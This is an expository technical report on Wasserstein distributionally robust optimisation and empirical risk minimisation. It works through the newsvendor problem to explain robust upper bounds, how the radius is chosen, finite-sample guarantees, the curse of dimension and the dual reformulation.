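# Bounding the loss of a data-driven decision: Wasserstein robust upper bounds and two-sided intervals from empirical risk minimisation

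## What has to be bounded, and the tools needed

Data-driven decision-making means choosing an action or a model from a finite sample of observations when the probability distribution behind them is unknown. For example, a shop sets its stock from past sales, or a learning algorithm sets a model's parameters from training data. The loss from either choice depends on future outcomes, and we want to know how large it will be on average. An estimate from the sample is usually too low, because the same data served to make the decision and to evaluate it.

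Two families of methods attach a guarantee to the estimate. Wasserstein distributionally robust optimisation (Wasserstein DRO) considers every distribution within a chosen distance of the sample, picks the decision whose worst expected loss over those distributions is smallest, and uses that worst value as an upper bound. The other approach minimises the average loss on the sample and puts a two-sided interval around the result. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, trace the robust approach to Herbert Scarf, who in 1958 studied an inventory problem in which the seller knows only the mean and variance of demand. A version of that problem, the newsvendor, can be solved by hand, so any bound can be checked against the exact answer.

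### The newsvendor

A newsvendor orders $x$ units before seeing the demand $\xi$. Each unsold unit costs 1 and each unit short costs 4, so the loss is

$$\ell(x,\xi) = \max(x-\xi,\,0) + 4\max(\xi-x,\,0).$$

Demand is uniform between 0 and 100. This is the source distribution, written $P$, from which the newsvendor's sample comes. The newsvendor does not know it. The expected loss of an order, meaning its average loss under $P$, is

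$$J(x) = \mathbb{E}_P[\ell(x,\xi)] = \frac{x^2}{200} + \frac{(100-x)^2}{50}.$$

Consider raising the order by one small unit. The extra unit stays unsold with probability $x/100$ and costs 1; with probability $1-x/100$ somebody wants it, and it saves 4. The two effects balance when $x/100 = 4(1-x/100)$, which gives $x = 80$. Besbes and Mouchtaki (2021), in *How Big Should Your Data Really Be?*, state the general rule: with a shortage cost $b$ and an overage cost $h$, the best order is the smallest one that covers demand with probability $b/(b+h)$, the critical quantile, here 0.8. The optimal loss, the smallest expected loss that any order reaches, is then $J^* = 32 + 8 = 40$. Completing the square gives a form that saves work later:

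$$J(x) = 40 + \frac{(x-80)^2}{40}.$$

An order of 70 or 90 therefore costs 42.5 on average, only slightly more than the best, while ordering nothing costs 200.

The loss on a single day varies far more than this. At an order of 80, a day with no demand costs 80 for the unsold units, and a day with demand of 100 also costs 80, for the 20 units short. A loss of $c$ between 0 and 80 arises from a demand of either $80-c$ or $80+c/4$. These two cases contribute densities of $1/100$ and $1/400$, which add up to $1/80$ for every $c$. The daily loss is therefore uniform between 0 and 80, with mean 40 and standard deviation $80/\sqrt{12} \approx 23.1$.

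The rest of the report also uses the Lipschitz constant $L$ of the loss, which is the most the loss can change per unit of distance the data point moves. One more unit of demand lowers the newsvendor's loss by 1 when demand is below the order and raises it by 4 when demand is above the order, so $L = 4$ for every order.

### Empirical risk minimisation and its optimism

The newsvendor has $N$ past demands $\xi_1,\dots,\xi_N$, which are independent draws from $P$. The empirical distribution $\hat P_N$ gives each of them weight $1/N$. Empirical risk minimisation (ERM), which operations researchers call sample average approximation, picks the decision $\hat x$ with the smallest average loss on the sample:

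$$\hat J(x) = \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N \ell(x,\xi_i), \qquad \hat J^* = \min_x \hat J(x) = \hat J(\hat x).$$

The value $\hat J^*$ is the empirical minimum. In the newsvendor problem, as Besbes and Mouchtaki note, ERM sorts the observed demands from smallest to largest and sets the order quantity to the one in position $0.8N$, rounded up.

Suppose the sample is 12, 35, 48, 71 and 90. ERM orders 71, the fourth smallest, because every order from 71 to 90 ties on this sample and the rule takes the lowest. The five losses are 59, 36, 23, 0 and 76, so the empirical minimum is 38.8. The true expected loss of ordering 71 is $40 + 81/40$, or about 42.0. A newsvendor who reported 38.8 would be understating the loss, since no order has an expected loss below 40.

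The lowest sample average loss underestimates the true expected loss of the chosen order on average, not just in an unlucky sample. For an order fixed in advance, the sample average is an unbiased estimate of the expected loss. But ERM picks the order after looking at the data, and an order can look good either because it is good or because it happened to suit the demands in the sample. For example, suppose three options all have a true expected loss of zero, and each is estimated with an independent normal error of mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The lowest of the three estimates averages about −0.85.

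Kuhn, Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues (2019), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, call the gap between the loss on new data and the loss on the sample the post-decision disappointment; on average it is never negative. Other fields have their own names for the phenomenon. Finance has the error-maximisation effect, decision analysis the optimizer's curse, stochastic programming the optimisation bias and machine learning overfitting. For uniform demand one can work out both sides of the gap exactly, averaging over all the samples the newsvendor might have drawn:

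| Sample size $N$ | Average empirical minimum | Average expected loss of the ERM order |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 33.3 | 52.4 |
| 20 | 38.1 | 42.4 |
| 100 | 39.6 | 40.4 |

The middle column equals $40N/(N+1)$ when $N$ is a multiple of 5. The true value, 40, lies between the two columns in every row. With five demands, the loss estimated from the sample is 33, but the resulting order costs 52.

The right-hand column also shows how well ERM chooses a decision, as distinct from how well it reports the loss. The regret of a decision is its expected loss minus the optimal loss, $J(\hat x) - J^*$, and with 20 demands the average regret is 2.4, or 6% of the optimal loss. Uniform demand is an easy case. Besbes and Mouchtaki calculate the exact worst-case regret over all demand distributions with a finite mean. At a critical quantile of 0.9, it is 26.8% of the optimal loss with 20 samples and 8.1% with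 100. At 0.8, their formula gives about 17% with 20 samples. An extra observation sometimes increases the worst-case regret. As the sample grows, however, ERM's regret shrinks at the best possible rate, which Lyu (2024) proves in *Regret Optimality of Sample Average Approximation for Data-Driven Newsvendor Problems* under general convexity conditions that go beyond the linear costs used here. In problems like this one, then, the case for correcting ERM's reported loss is stronger than the case for replacing its decision.

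### The Wasserstein distance

The error of the sample average as an estimate of the expected loss depends on how far $\hat P_N$ is from $P$. A similar error arises when the decision is used under a deployment distribution $Q$ that differs from the source. In both cases we need a distance between distributions.

If two distributions are piles of earth, each with total mass 1, the Wasserstein distance between them is the least work needed to turn one pile into the other, where work is mass times distance moved. Suppose the first pile has half its mass at 40 and half at 60, and the second has half at 50 and half at 90. Moving the earth at 40 to 50 and the earth at 60 to 90 takes $\tfrac12\cdot10 + \tfrac12\cdot30 = 20$ units of work. Moving 40 to 90 and 60 to 50 takes 30. The first plan is optimal, so the distance is 20. On a line, matching mass in order from lowest to highest is always optimal.

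Formally, a transport plan is a joint distribution $\pi$ of a pair $(\xi,\xi')$ in which $\xi$ has distribution $P$ and $\xi'$ has distribution $Q$. The distance (of type 1, the only type needed for now) is

$$W(P,Q) = \inf_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_\pi\,\lVert \xi-\xi'\rVert .$$

Some other measures of discrepancy fail at this task. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2015), in *Data-Driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric*, point out that the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a common choice in statistics, cannot put a continuous source distribution near a finite sample. Every distribution within a finite divergence of $\hat P_N$ must place positive mass on each sample point, which a continuous distribution never does. A set built from this divergence therefore contains a continuous source with probability zero, however large the sample. A Wasserstein ball can contain continuous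 distributions because spreading the mass at each sample point over a small neighbourhood produces only a small Wasserstein distance.

The link from distance to loss is the Kantorovich-Rubinstein theorem. It states that $W(P,Q)$ equals the largest difference in expectation, between $P$ and $Q$, of any function whose Lipschitz constant is at most 1. Dividing a loss by its own constant $L$ turns it into such a function, and therefore

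$$\bigl\lvert \mathbb{E}_P[\ell(x,\xi)] - \mathbb{E}_Q[\ell(x,\xi)] \bigr\rvert \;\le\; L\cdot W(P,Q).$$

The inequality also has a direct proof, which *First-Order Methods for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Constrained Optimization* (2026) uses in a slightly more general setting. For any transport plan, the difference between the two expectations is the average of $\ell(x,\xi)-\ell(x,\xi')$ over the plan's pairs $(\xi,\xi')$. Each of these terms is at most $L$ times the distance between $\xi$ and $\xi'$, so the average is at most $L$ times the plan's average distance. The difference between the expectations does not depend on the plan, so the bound holds for the plan with the smallest average distance.

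For the two piles the ceiling is $4\cdot 20 = 80$. An order of 40 has an expected loss of 40 under the first pile and 120 under the second, so the difference equals the ceiling. An order of 80 has expected losses of 30 and 35, a difference of only 5. The bound depends on the loss only through its steepest slope, so it can be very loose if the earth moves mostly across the gentle side or if gains and losses cancel. Much of the work on tightening these methods aims to reduce this looseness.

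The optimal losses under $P$ and $Q$ also differ by at most $L\cdot W(P,Q)$, provided all the allowed decisions share the constant $L$. The loss of the best decision for $P$ is at most $L\cdot W(P,Q)$ higher under $Q$ than under $P$. Under $Q$, the best decision for $Q$ does at least as well, so the optimal loss rises by no more than this amount. Swapping $P$ and $Q$ gives the other direction.

These bounds require some limit on how fast the loss grows. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn give the example of a squared loss $\xi^2$ with all the mass at 0. Moving a hundredth of the mass to 100 is a transport distance of 1 and raises the expected loss to 100. Moving a ten-thousandth of it to 10,000 is also a distance of 1 but raises the expected loss to 10,000. The expected loss therefore has no upper bound over the distributions within distance 1.

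### Four quantities, and what 95% refers to

The Wasserstein ball of radius $\rho$ around $P$ contains every distribution within distance $\rho$ of it. With the ball comes the last of the quantities that a bound might concern, the optimal worst-case loss:

$$J^*_\rho = \min_x\ \sup_{Q:\,W(P,Q)\le\rho} \mathbb{E}_Q[\ell(x,\xi)].$$

The values below are for the newsvendor with the five demands above, and a radius of 5.

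| Quantity | Symbol | Depends on the sample? | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected loss of the chosen decision | $J(\hat x)$ | yes | 42.0 |
| Optimal loss | $J^*$ | no | 40 |
| Regret | $J(\hat x)-J^*$ | yes | 2.0 |
| Optimal worst-case loss | $J^*_\rho$ | no | 60 |

The 60 comes from the Kantorovich-Rubinstein bound, $40 + 4\cdot5$, and is attained when the order stays at 80 and every demand above 80 rises by 25. A fifth of the mass moves 25 units, so the distance is 5, and the expected loss rises by $\tfrac15\cdot25\cdot4 = 20$. If demand could not exceed 100, this shift would be impossible and the worst case would be below 60. The loss under one particular changed distribution can also be well below the worst case over the ball. For example, a change to demand uniform between 0 and 110 is at the same distance but raises the loss of that order only to about 45.5. Li, Mao and colleagues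 (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts*, observe that most existing theory bounds either the worst case or the loss with no change, and gives little information about the loss under the one distribution that a user will meet in deployment.

The optimal loss and the optimal worst-case loss can also come from different decisions. Lee and Raginsky (2017) study the worst-case loss as a target in its own right in *Minimax Statistical Learning with Wasserstein Distances*, and give an example with data uniform between 0 and 1. The first decision always loses 1. The second loses nothing when the data point is below 1 and a large amount, say 100, when it is 1 or more. ERM always picks the second, which is the right choice if the distribution doesn't change, since its expected loss is 0. But moving the top tenth of the distribution up to 1 is a shift of only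 0.005 in transport distance, and it raises the second decision's expected loss to 10. At that radius the optimal worst-case loss is 1, achieved by the first decision.

A bound must specify which of these quantities it covers, because guarantees carry over in one direction only. The optimal loss can never exceed the expected loss of the chosen decision, $J^* \le J(\hat x)$. An upper bound on $J(\hat x)$ is therefore also one on $J^*$, and a lower bound on $J^*$ is also one on $J(\hat x)$, but the reverse does not hold in either case. In *Statistical Properties of Robust Satisficing*, Li, Xu and Zhan (2024) bound both quantities in a single chain, lower bound $\le J^* \le J(\hat x) \le$ upper bound, so the width of the interval also limits the regret. Their comparison with Wasserstein DRO understates what the robust certificate, the optimal value of the robust problem, guarantees. They describe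 it as a bound on $J^*$ only, whereas Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn prove the stronger result that it bounds the expected loss of the robust decision. The confusion comes partly from custom. According to the survey by Kuhn and colleagues, statisticians mostly study regret, while operations researchers mostly study how far the loss on new data can exceed a reported figure, which does not require knowing the optimal decision.

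Finally, there is the probability attached to a bound. A typical guarantee for a reported upper bound $\hat U$ reads

$$P^N\bigl\{\,J(\hat x) \le \hat U\,\bigr\} \ge 0.95,$$

where $P^N$ is the distribution of a whole sample of $N$ independent draws. Before anyone collects the data, the sample is random, and so are the decision $\hat x$ and the bound $\hat U$ that follow from it. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn call the probability on the left the reliability of the bound. One can picture a thousand newsvendors who all face the same demand distribution, each with their own sample, order and bound. On average at least 950 of them hold a bound that is true. For any single newsvendor the matter is already settled: with the five demands above, the order is 71, its expected loss is 42.0, and the reported bound is either above that or below it.

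The 95% is the probability, over samples drawn from $P$, that the bound holds for the expected loss under $P$. The bound does not limit the loss on any single day, and a newsvendor who orders 80 with a valid bound of 41 on the expected loss will still lose more than 41 on nearly half of all days. If demand in deployment follows a different distribution $Q$, the bound needs an extra term, such as $L\cdot W(P,Q)$, to cover the expected loss under $Q$.

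## Setting the radius and stating the robust upper bound

The newsvendor does not know the source distribution $P$, so Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn centre a Wasserstein ball on the empirical distribution of the sample and make it large enough that it probably contains $P$. Their procedure has four steps.

1. Choose an error probability $\beta$, such as 5%, and collect $N$ independent observations.
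2. Compute a radius $\rho$ for which the ball around the empirical distribution $\hat P_N$ contains $P$ with probability at least $1-\beta$.
3. Find the decision $\hat x_\rho$ whose worst expected loss over the ball is smallest.
4. Report that worst expected loss, the robust certificate, as an upper bound on the expected loss of $\hat x_\rho$.

In symbols, the worst expected loss of a decision $x$ and the certificate are

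$$\hat J_\rho(x) = \sup_{Q:\,W(Q,\hat P_N)\le\rho} \mathbb{E}_Q[\ell(x,\xi)], \qquad \hat J^*_\rho = \min_x \hat J_\rho(x) = \hat J_\rho(\hat x_\rho).$$

With a radius of zero, the ball contains only $\hat P_N$ and the procedure reduces to ERM. For many losses, step 3 is an ordinary convex optimisation problem even though it involves infinitely many distributions, as the next section explains. The statistical difficulty is in step 2.

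### How far a sample lies from its source

The distance $W(P,\hat P_N)$ varies from sample to sample. Fournier and Guillin (2013), in *On the rate of convergence in Wasserstein distance of the empirical measure*, bound the probability that it is large. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn use their result under a light-tail condition: for some exponent $a>1$, the mean $A = \mathbb{E}_P[\exp(\lVert\xi\rVert^a)]$ is finite. Let $m$ be the number of coordinates in a data point, so that $m=1$ for one newspaper and $m=10$ for a shop that stocks ten titles. For every $N$ and every $m$ other than 2,

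$$P^N\bigl\{W(P,\hat P_N)\ge\rho\bigr\} \;\le\; \begin{cases} c_1\exp\bigl(-c_2N\rho^{\max\{m,2\}}\bigr) & \text{if } \rho\le 1,\\ c_1\exp\bigl(-c_2N\rho^{a}\bigr) & \text{if } \rho>1,\end{cases}$$

where the positive constants $c_1$ and $c_2$ depend only on $a$, $A$ and $m$. The case $m=2$ has a similar bound with an extra logarithm. Setting the right-hand side equal to $\beta$ and solving for $\rho$ gives the radius:

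$$\rho_N(\beta) = \begin{cases} \left(\dfrac{\log(c_1/\beta)}{c_2N}\right)^{1/\max\{m,2\}} & \text{if } N\ge \log(c_1/\beta)/c_2,\\[2ex] \left(\dfrac{\log(c_1/\beta)}{c_2N}\right)^{1/a} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The radius shrinks to zero as $N$ grows. It depends on the error probability only through its logarithm, so raising the confidence level increases the radius only slightly. The ball contains every distribution that a hypothesis test based on the Wasserstein distance would not reject at level $\beta$.

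Any bounded demand meets the light-tail condition, and so does normally distributed demand, with $a<2$. Exponentially distributed demand does not, because $\exp(\xi^a)$ grows faster than the density falls whenever $a>1$. Fournier and Guillin also prove versions under weaker conditions. One requires $\exp(\gamma\lVert\xi\rVert^\alpha)$ to have a finite mean for some $\gamma>0$ and some $\alpha$ below 1, which exponential demand satisfies. Another requires only a finite moment of some order $q$ above 2. The bound on the error probability then contains a term that falls roughly like $N(N\rho)^{-q}$, so the radius can grow with a power of $1/\beta$. With $q=3$, moving from 95% to 99.9% confidence multiplies the part of the radius due to this term by about 3.7.

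### The guarantee and its proof

The finite-sample guarantee of Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn states that, under the light-tail condition and with the radius $\rho=\rho_N(\beta)$,

$$P^N\bigl\{\,J(\hat x_\rho)\le \hat J^*_\rho\,\bigr\}\ge 1-\beta .$$

The proof takes five lines.

1. By the choice of radius, the event $W(P,\hat P_N)\le\rho$ has probability at least $1-\beta$. Suppose that it has occurred.
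2. Then $P$ is one of the distributions over which the supremum in $\hat J_\rho(x)$ runs, so $J(x)\le\hat J_\rho(x)$.
3. Line 2 holds for every decision $x$ at once, because whether $P$ is in the ball has nothing to do with $x$. It therefore holds for $\hat x_\rho$, even though the newsvendor used the same sample to choose it: $J(\hat x_\rho)\le\hat J_\rho(\hat x_\rho)$.
4. The decision $\hat x_\rho$ minimises $\hat J_\rho$, so $\hat J_\rho(\hat x_\rho)=\hat J^*_\rho$.
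5. Hence $J(\hat x_\rho)\le\hat J^*_\rho$ whenever the event in line 1 occurs, which has probability at least $1-\beta$.

Whenever the certificate is an upper bound on $J(\hat x_\rho)$, it is also an upper bound on the optimal loss $J^*$, because $J^* \le J(\hat x_\rho)$.

Line 3 accounts for the optimism of ERM because a single event, that the ball contains $P$, makes the bound hold for all decisions at once, including those chosen from the sample. The newsvendor can apply it to the ERM order, since $J(\hat x)\le\hat J_\rho(\hat x)$, or to an order that a manager picked by intuition. If the newsvendor changes the shortage cost from 4 to 6 after seeing the data, both bounds still hold together with 95% confidence. As the survey by Kuhn and colleagues notes, a bound of this kind does not depend on how complex the loss or the set of decisions is. This generality requires a large radius, because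 the ball must allow for every difference between $P$ and the sample, including those that don't affect the newsvendor's loss.

The proof does not require the ball to be centred on the empirical distribution. In *Learning the Center and Radius of Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets*, Guo (2026) centres it on a forecasting model's predicted distribution and proves the same guarantee, provided that the ball contains $P$ with the stated probability. In Guo's experiments on newsvendor and portfolio problems, these calibrated balls could improve reliability, but they did not automatically have smaller radii or lead to better decisions.

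By line 2, the supremum is at least $J(x)$, but the line does not limit how far above $J(x)$ it lies. A certificate of 90 is compatible with an expected loss of 89 or of 40. Bounding the optimal loss from below requires minimising over the ball as well. The resulting best-case value is the smallest expected loss over all decisions and all distributions in the ball, and it is at most $J^*$ whenever the ball contains $P$.

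A Lipschitz constant also limits the gap. If the ball contains $P$, every other distribution in it lies within $2\rho$ of $P$: at most $\rho$ to the centre and at most $\rho$ back out. The worst expected loss of the best decision for $P$ is then at most $J^*+2L\rho$, and the certificate cannot exceed this, so

$$J^*\;\le\; J(\hat x_\rho)\;\le\;\hat J^*_\rho\;\le\; J^*+2L\rho .$$

The chain also limits the regret of the robust decision to $2L\rho$. How useful that is depends on the size of the radius.

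### The newsvendor's radius

Demand for the newspaper has one dimension and lies between 0 and 100, and this is enough to compute a radius without unknown constants. Let $F(t)$ be the probability under $P$ that demand is at most $t$, and let $F_N(t)$ be the share of the sample at or below $t$. When earth moves along a line in order, the amount that has to cross the point $t$ is $|F(t)-F_N(t)|$. Adding up over all points gives the distance:

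$$W(P,\hat P_N) = \int_0^{100}|F(t)-F_N(t)|\,dt \;\le\; 100\,\max_t|F(t)-F_N(t)| .$$

The Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz inequality, a classical result about the largest gap between the two curves, holds for every distribution on the line:

$$P^N\Bigl\{\max_t|F(t)-F_N(t)|>s\Bigr\}\le 2e^{-2Ns^2}.$$

Setting the right-hand side to $\beta$ and multiplying the resulting gap by 100 yields

$$\rho = 100\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\beta)}{2N}} ,$$

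which is $135.8/\sqrt N$ at 95% confidence. With 100 observations the radius is 13.6. The formula does not use the fact that demand is uniform, only that it cannot exceed 100. If the newsvendor knew only that it could not exceed 200, the radius would double. Raising the confidence to 99.9% increases it from 13.6 to 19.5.

If the distributions in the ball can assign probability to arbitrarily large demand, the certificate is the empirical minimum plus $L\rho$, which is $4\rho$ here. The next section derives this formula. The table gives the certificate's average over samples. The true optimal loss is 40.

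| Observations | Radius | $4\rho$ | Average certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 30.4 | 121.5 | 159.6 |
| 100 | 13.6 | 54.3 | 93.9 |
| 1,000 | 4.3 | 17.2 | 57.1 |
| 10,000 | 1.4 | 5.4 | 45.4 |
| 18,444 | 1.0 | 4.0 | 44.0 |

With 100 observations the certificate is more than twice the true value. It is also looser than the bound of 80 that holds without data, because an order of 80 loses at most 80 when demand is between 0 and 100. The average certificate drops below 80 only at about 180 observations. Excluding demands above 100 from the ball would lower the certificate, but not the radius. To bring the radius down to 1, the newsvendor needs about 18,400 observations, or fifty years of daily sales.

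Much of this excess comes from the step that replaces the area between the curves with 100 times the largest gap. For 100 uniform demands, the distance between the sample and its source distribution averages about 3.1 and exceeds 5.8 in only 5% of samples. A radius of 13.6 therefore fails to cover the source distribution in fewer than one sample in 10,000, although the newsvendor accepted a failure in one sample out of 20.

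Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn cite this kind of slack as one reason the radius formula is over-conservative in practice. They add that the certificate may be a valid bound even when the ball does not contain $P$, and that the formula gives the same radius for every sample of a given size. Blanchet and Kang (2016), in *Sample Out-of-Sample Inference Based on Wasserstein Distance*, call the resulting bounds "rather pessimistic". A later section covers smaller radii, for which the ball need not contain the source distribution.

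### Explicit constants beyond one dimension

The inequality above for $F_N$ holds only on the line, and Fournier and Guillin do not give values for $c_1$ and $c_2$. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn note that the constants can be computed from the proof, but the resulting ball is larger than necessary. *Dynamics of Data-driven Ambiguity Sets for Hyperbolic Conservation Laws with Uncertain Inputs* (2020) calls the calculation cumbersome, but notes that the ratio of the radii for two sample sizes is explicit once the confidence is fixed. For bounded data, *Data-driven ambiguity sets with probabilistic guarantees for dynamic processes* (2019) separates out the effect of the data's range, leaving constants that depend only on the dimension and the type of the distance.

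For explicit constants, the survey by Kuhn and colleagues refers readers to Fournier. The main theorem of Fournier (2022), *Convergence of the empirical measure in expected Wasserstein distance*, bounds the mean of the distance over samples, not the probability that the distance exceeds a given radius. For data in a ball of diameter 1, the mean is at most $2.42/\sqrt N$ in one dimension and, with Euclidean distance, at most $5.73/N^{1/10}$ in ten dimensions.

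To turn a bound on the mean Wasserstein distance into a radius, we add an allowance for samples that are worse than average. *High-Confidence Data-Driven Ambiguity Sets for Time-Varying Linear Systems* (2021) does this for bounded data in three or more dimensions. A simple version of the allowance follows from McDiarmid's inequality, which limits how far a quantity strays from its mean when no single observation affects it much. Replacing one observation moves a mass of $1/N$ over at most the diameter $D$ of the data's range, so it changes this distance by at most $D/N$. The inequality then gives an allowance of $D\sqrt{\log(1/\beta)/(2N)}$.

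For the newsvendor with 100 observations, Fournier's bound on the mean is 24.2 and the allowance is 12.2. The total of 36.4 is far above the 13.6 from the one-dimensional argument. In ten dimensions the allowance adds little to the radius, but the bound on the mean, $5.73/N^{1/10}$, stays above 1 until $N$ reaches about 38 million. No two distributions on a range of diameter 1 are more than 1 apart, so with fewer observations a ball of this radius contains every distribution on the range, and the certificate does not depend on the sample.

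### The dimension problem

Better constants would help only to a limited extent, because the rate is slow. For $m$ above 2 the radius shrinks like $N^{-1/m}$, so halving it takes $2^m$ times as many observations, or 1,024 times as many in ten dimensions.

A better proof would not improve this rate. Fournier and Guillin explain it with data that are uniform on a cube. If the cube is divided into about $N$ small cubes with sides proportional to $N^{-1/m}$, a fixed share of them will probably contain no observation, and a fixed part of the mass in each empty cube has to travel a distance of order $N^{-1/m}$ to reach the nearest observation. *Sharp asymptotic and finite-sample rates of convergence of empirical measures* (2017) notes that the lower bound holds for any distribution on at most $N$ points, so choosing the points more cleverly would not change the rate. The 2019 tutorial by Kuhn and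 colleagues concludes that the empirical distribution is essentially optimal among such distributions.

A short calculation puts numbers on this limit. Let the source be uniform on a cube of side 1, and measure the distance between two points by their largest coordinate difference. The points within $r$ of a given observation then fill a cube of side $2r$, so the points within $r$ of any of the $N$ observations fill a volume of at most $N(2r)^m$. It follows that the average distance from a random point of the cube to the nearest observation is at least

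$$\int_0^{\frac12N^{-1/m}}\bigl(1-N(2r)^m\bigr)\,dr = \frac{m}{2(m+1)}\,N^{-1/m}.$$

Every transport plan must move mass at least that far on average, so this is also a lower bound on $W(P,\hat P_N)$, wherever the observations fall. The last column of the table gives the number of observations needed before $W(P,\hat P_N)$ can be as small as 0.1.

| Dimension $m$ | Factor of data that halves the radius | Fewest observations for a distance of 0.1 |
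|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 53 |
| 5 | 32 | 1,256 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 3.8 million |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 36 trillion |

With fewer observations, a ball of radius 0.1 around the sample cannot contain the source at all, however lucky the sample.

The rate can be faster for sources with a simpler structure. If the source puts half its mass on each of two points, the mean distance falls like $N^{-1/2}$ in any dimension. For sources with independent coordinates, *Structured ambiguity sets for distributionally robust optimization* (Chaouach, Oomen and Boskos, 2023) builds a separate ball for each coordinate and admits only distributions that have independent coordinates and whose marginals lie in the corresponding balls. This set contains the source with a probability equal to the product of the separate confidences, and each ball shrinks at the fast one-dimensional rate.

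A shop sells ten newspaper titles, each with a demand between 0 and 100, and has 100 days of sales data. If the demands are independent, 95% confidence overall requires a confidence of $0.95^{1/10}$, or about 99.5%, for each of the ten balls. The formula for the line then gives a radius of 17.3 per title, only a little more than the 13.6 for a single title. Demands for newspapers on the same street are hardly independent, though, since rain and big news affect them all. Chaouach and colleagues have in mind cases such as separate robots subject to unrelated disturbances. Independence is unnecessary for the shop if its total loss is the sum of the ten titles' losses, because the expected total then depends only on each title's own demand distribution. Ten balls with an error probability of 0.5% each have a combined error probability of at most 5%, whatever the dependence, and their radius is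 also 17.3.

### Consistency, and losses for which it fails

Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn prove that the certificate approaches the optimal loss as the sample size $N$ grows, if the error probability $\beta_N$ falls fast enough that the sum $\beta_1+\beta_2+\dots$ is finite but slowly enough that the radius $\rho_N(\beta_N)$ still tends to 0. They suggest $\beta_N=e^{-\sqrt N}$.

- Suppose that the loss grows at most linearly in the data, meaning $|\ell(x,\xi)|\le C(1+\lVert\xi\rVert)$ for some constant $C$, and is upper semicontinuous in $\xi$, meaning that at any jump it takes the higher value. Then, with probability 1, the certificate converges to $J^*$ from above.
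- Suppose in addition that the set of allowed decisions is closed and that the loss is lower semicontinuous in $x$, meaning that at any jump in $x$ it takes the lower value. Then, with probability 1, any limit point of the robust decisions is an optimal decision.

For a Lipschitz loss, the first part follows from the chain of inequalities above. When the error probabilities have a finite sum, the Borel-Cantelli lemma implies that only finitely many of the balls miss $P$. From some sample size on, the certificate therefore lies between $J^*$ and $J^*+2L\rho_N$, so it converges to $J^*$ as $\rho_N$ goes to zero. For other losses that meet the conditions, Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn also approximate the loss from above by Lipschitz functions.

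In the newsvendor problem, letting $\beta_N$ shrink with $N$ makes the radius larger. At 10,000 observations, the formula for the line gives a radius of 7.1 with $\beta_N=e^{-\sqrt N}$, compared with 1.4 at a fixed 95% confidence level. The choice $\beta_N=1/N^2$ also has a finite sum and gives a radius of 3.1.

Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn give small examples in which the convergence fails without these conditions. In one, the data lie between 0 and 1, the source puts all its mass on 0, and the loss is 0 at 0 and 1 everywhere else. The optimal loss is therefore 0, and since every observation equals 0, the empirical distribution matches the source exactly. But for any positive radius $\rho$ up to 1, the ball contains the distribution with all its mass at $\rho$, whose expected loss is 1, so the certificate is 1 at every sample size. The loss is not upper semicontinuous, because it takes the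 lower value at its jump.

With the squared loss $\xi^2$, the same source and unbounded data, the certificate is infinite at every positive radius, for the reason given in the previous section. More data would not help, because the ball is already centred exactly on the source. But if the data have a known bounded range and the ball contains only distributions on that range, the squared loss is Lipschitz there and the certificate converges.

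The condition on jumps in $x$ matters for the decision rather than for the certificate. Suppose the decision is a number between 0 and 1, and the loss is 0 below one half and 1 from one half upwards, whatever the data. The decisions $(N-1)/(2N)$ are optimal for both the true and the robust problem, but they converge to one half, where the loss is 1.

For squared losses on unbounded data, the usual remedy is the Wasserstein distance of type 2, which averages the squared distance moved and takes the square root. The 2019 tutorial by Kuhn and colleagues states the consistency theorem for a distance of any type $p$ and losses that grow no faster than $\lVert\xi\rVert^p$. A ball of type 2 needs a larger radius. According to Chaouach and colleagues, the radius for type $p$ shrinks like $N^{-1/\max\{m,2p\}}$, which for type 2 in one dimension is $N^{-1/4}$. Both reviews by Kuhn and colleagues give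 $N^{-1/2}$ for this case, but that is the rate for the square of the distance. A distribution with half its mass at 0 and half at 1 confirms the slower rate. The sample's share of ones typically differs from one half by about $1/\sqrt N$, and that much mass has to move a distance of 1. The average squared distance is then about $N^{-1/2}$ and its square root about $N^{-1/4}$, so halving the radius takes 16 times as many observations.

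## Solving the minimax problem

The robust problem replaces ERM's sample average with a maximum over every distribution in the ball. The worst distribution depends on the order, so the maximum has to be solved again for each order. If demand cannot exceed 100, for example, the loss from an order of 0 grows as demand rises, while the loss from an order of 100 grows as demand falls.

Kuhn and colleagues call the inner maximisation nature's subproblem. It has infinitely many variables, since a distribution can put mass anywhere, but few constraints, so its dual has few variables and infinitely many constraints. For many losses, the dual's constraints reduce to a finite number.

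### From distributions to a single multiplier

Fix a decision $x$, and let $\Xi$ be the set of values a data point can take. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn derive the dual as follows.

1. Each observation $\xi_i$ carries a mass of $1/N$, and a transport plan spreads this mass over $\Xi$ according to some distribution $Q_i$. Choosing a distribution $Q$ in the ball therefore amounts to choosing $Q_1,\dots,Q_N$ whose average transport distance, $\frac1N\sum_i\mathbb{E}_{Q_i}\lVert\xi-\xi_i\rVert$, is at most $\rho$.
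2. The transport budget $\rho$ is all that links the observations. Put a price $\lambda\ge0$ on each unit of transport and add $\lambda$ times the unspent budget to the expected loss. The addition is never negative, so
$$\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell(x,\xi)]\le\lambda\rho+\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\mathbb{E}_{Q_i}\bigl[\ell(x,\xi)-\lambda\lVert\xi-\xi_i\rVert\bigr].$$
3. An average never exceeds the largest value, so each expectation on the right is at most the largest value of the bracket over $\Xi$.
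4. The resulting bound holds for every $Q$ in the ball and for every $\lambda$, so the smallest such bound is still at least the worst expected loss.

For any positive radius, the two are in fact equal:

$$\hat J_\rho(x)=\min_{\lambda\ge0}\Bigl\{\lambda\rho+\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\sup_{\xi\in\Xi}\bigl[\ell(x,\xi)-\lambda\lVert\xi-\xi_i\rVert\bigr]\Bigr\}.$$

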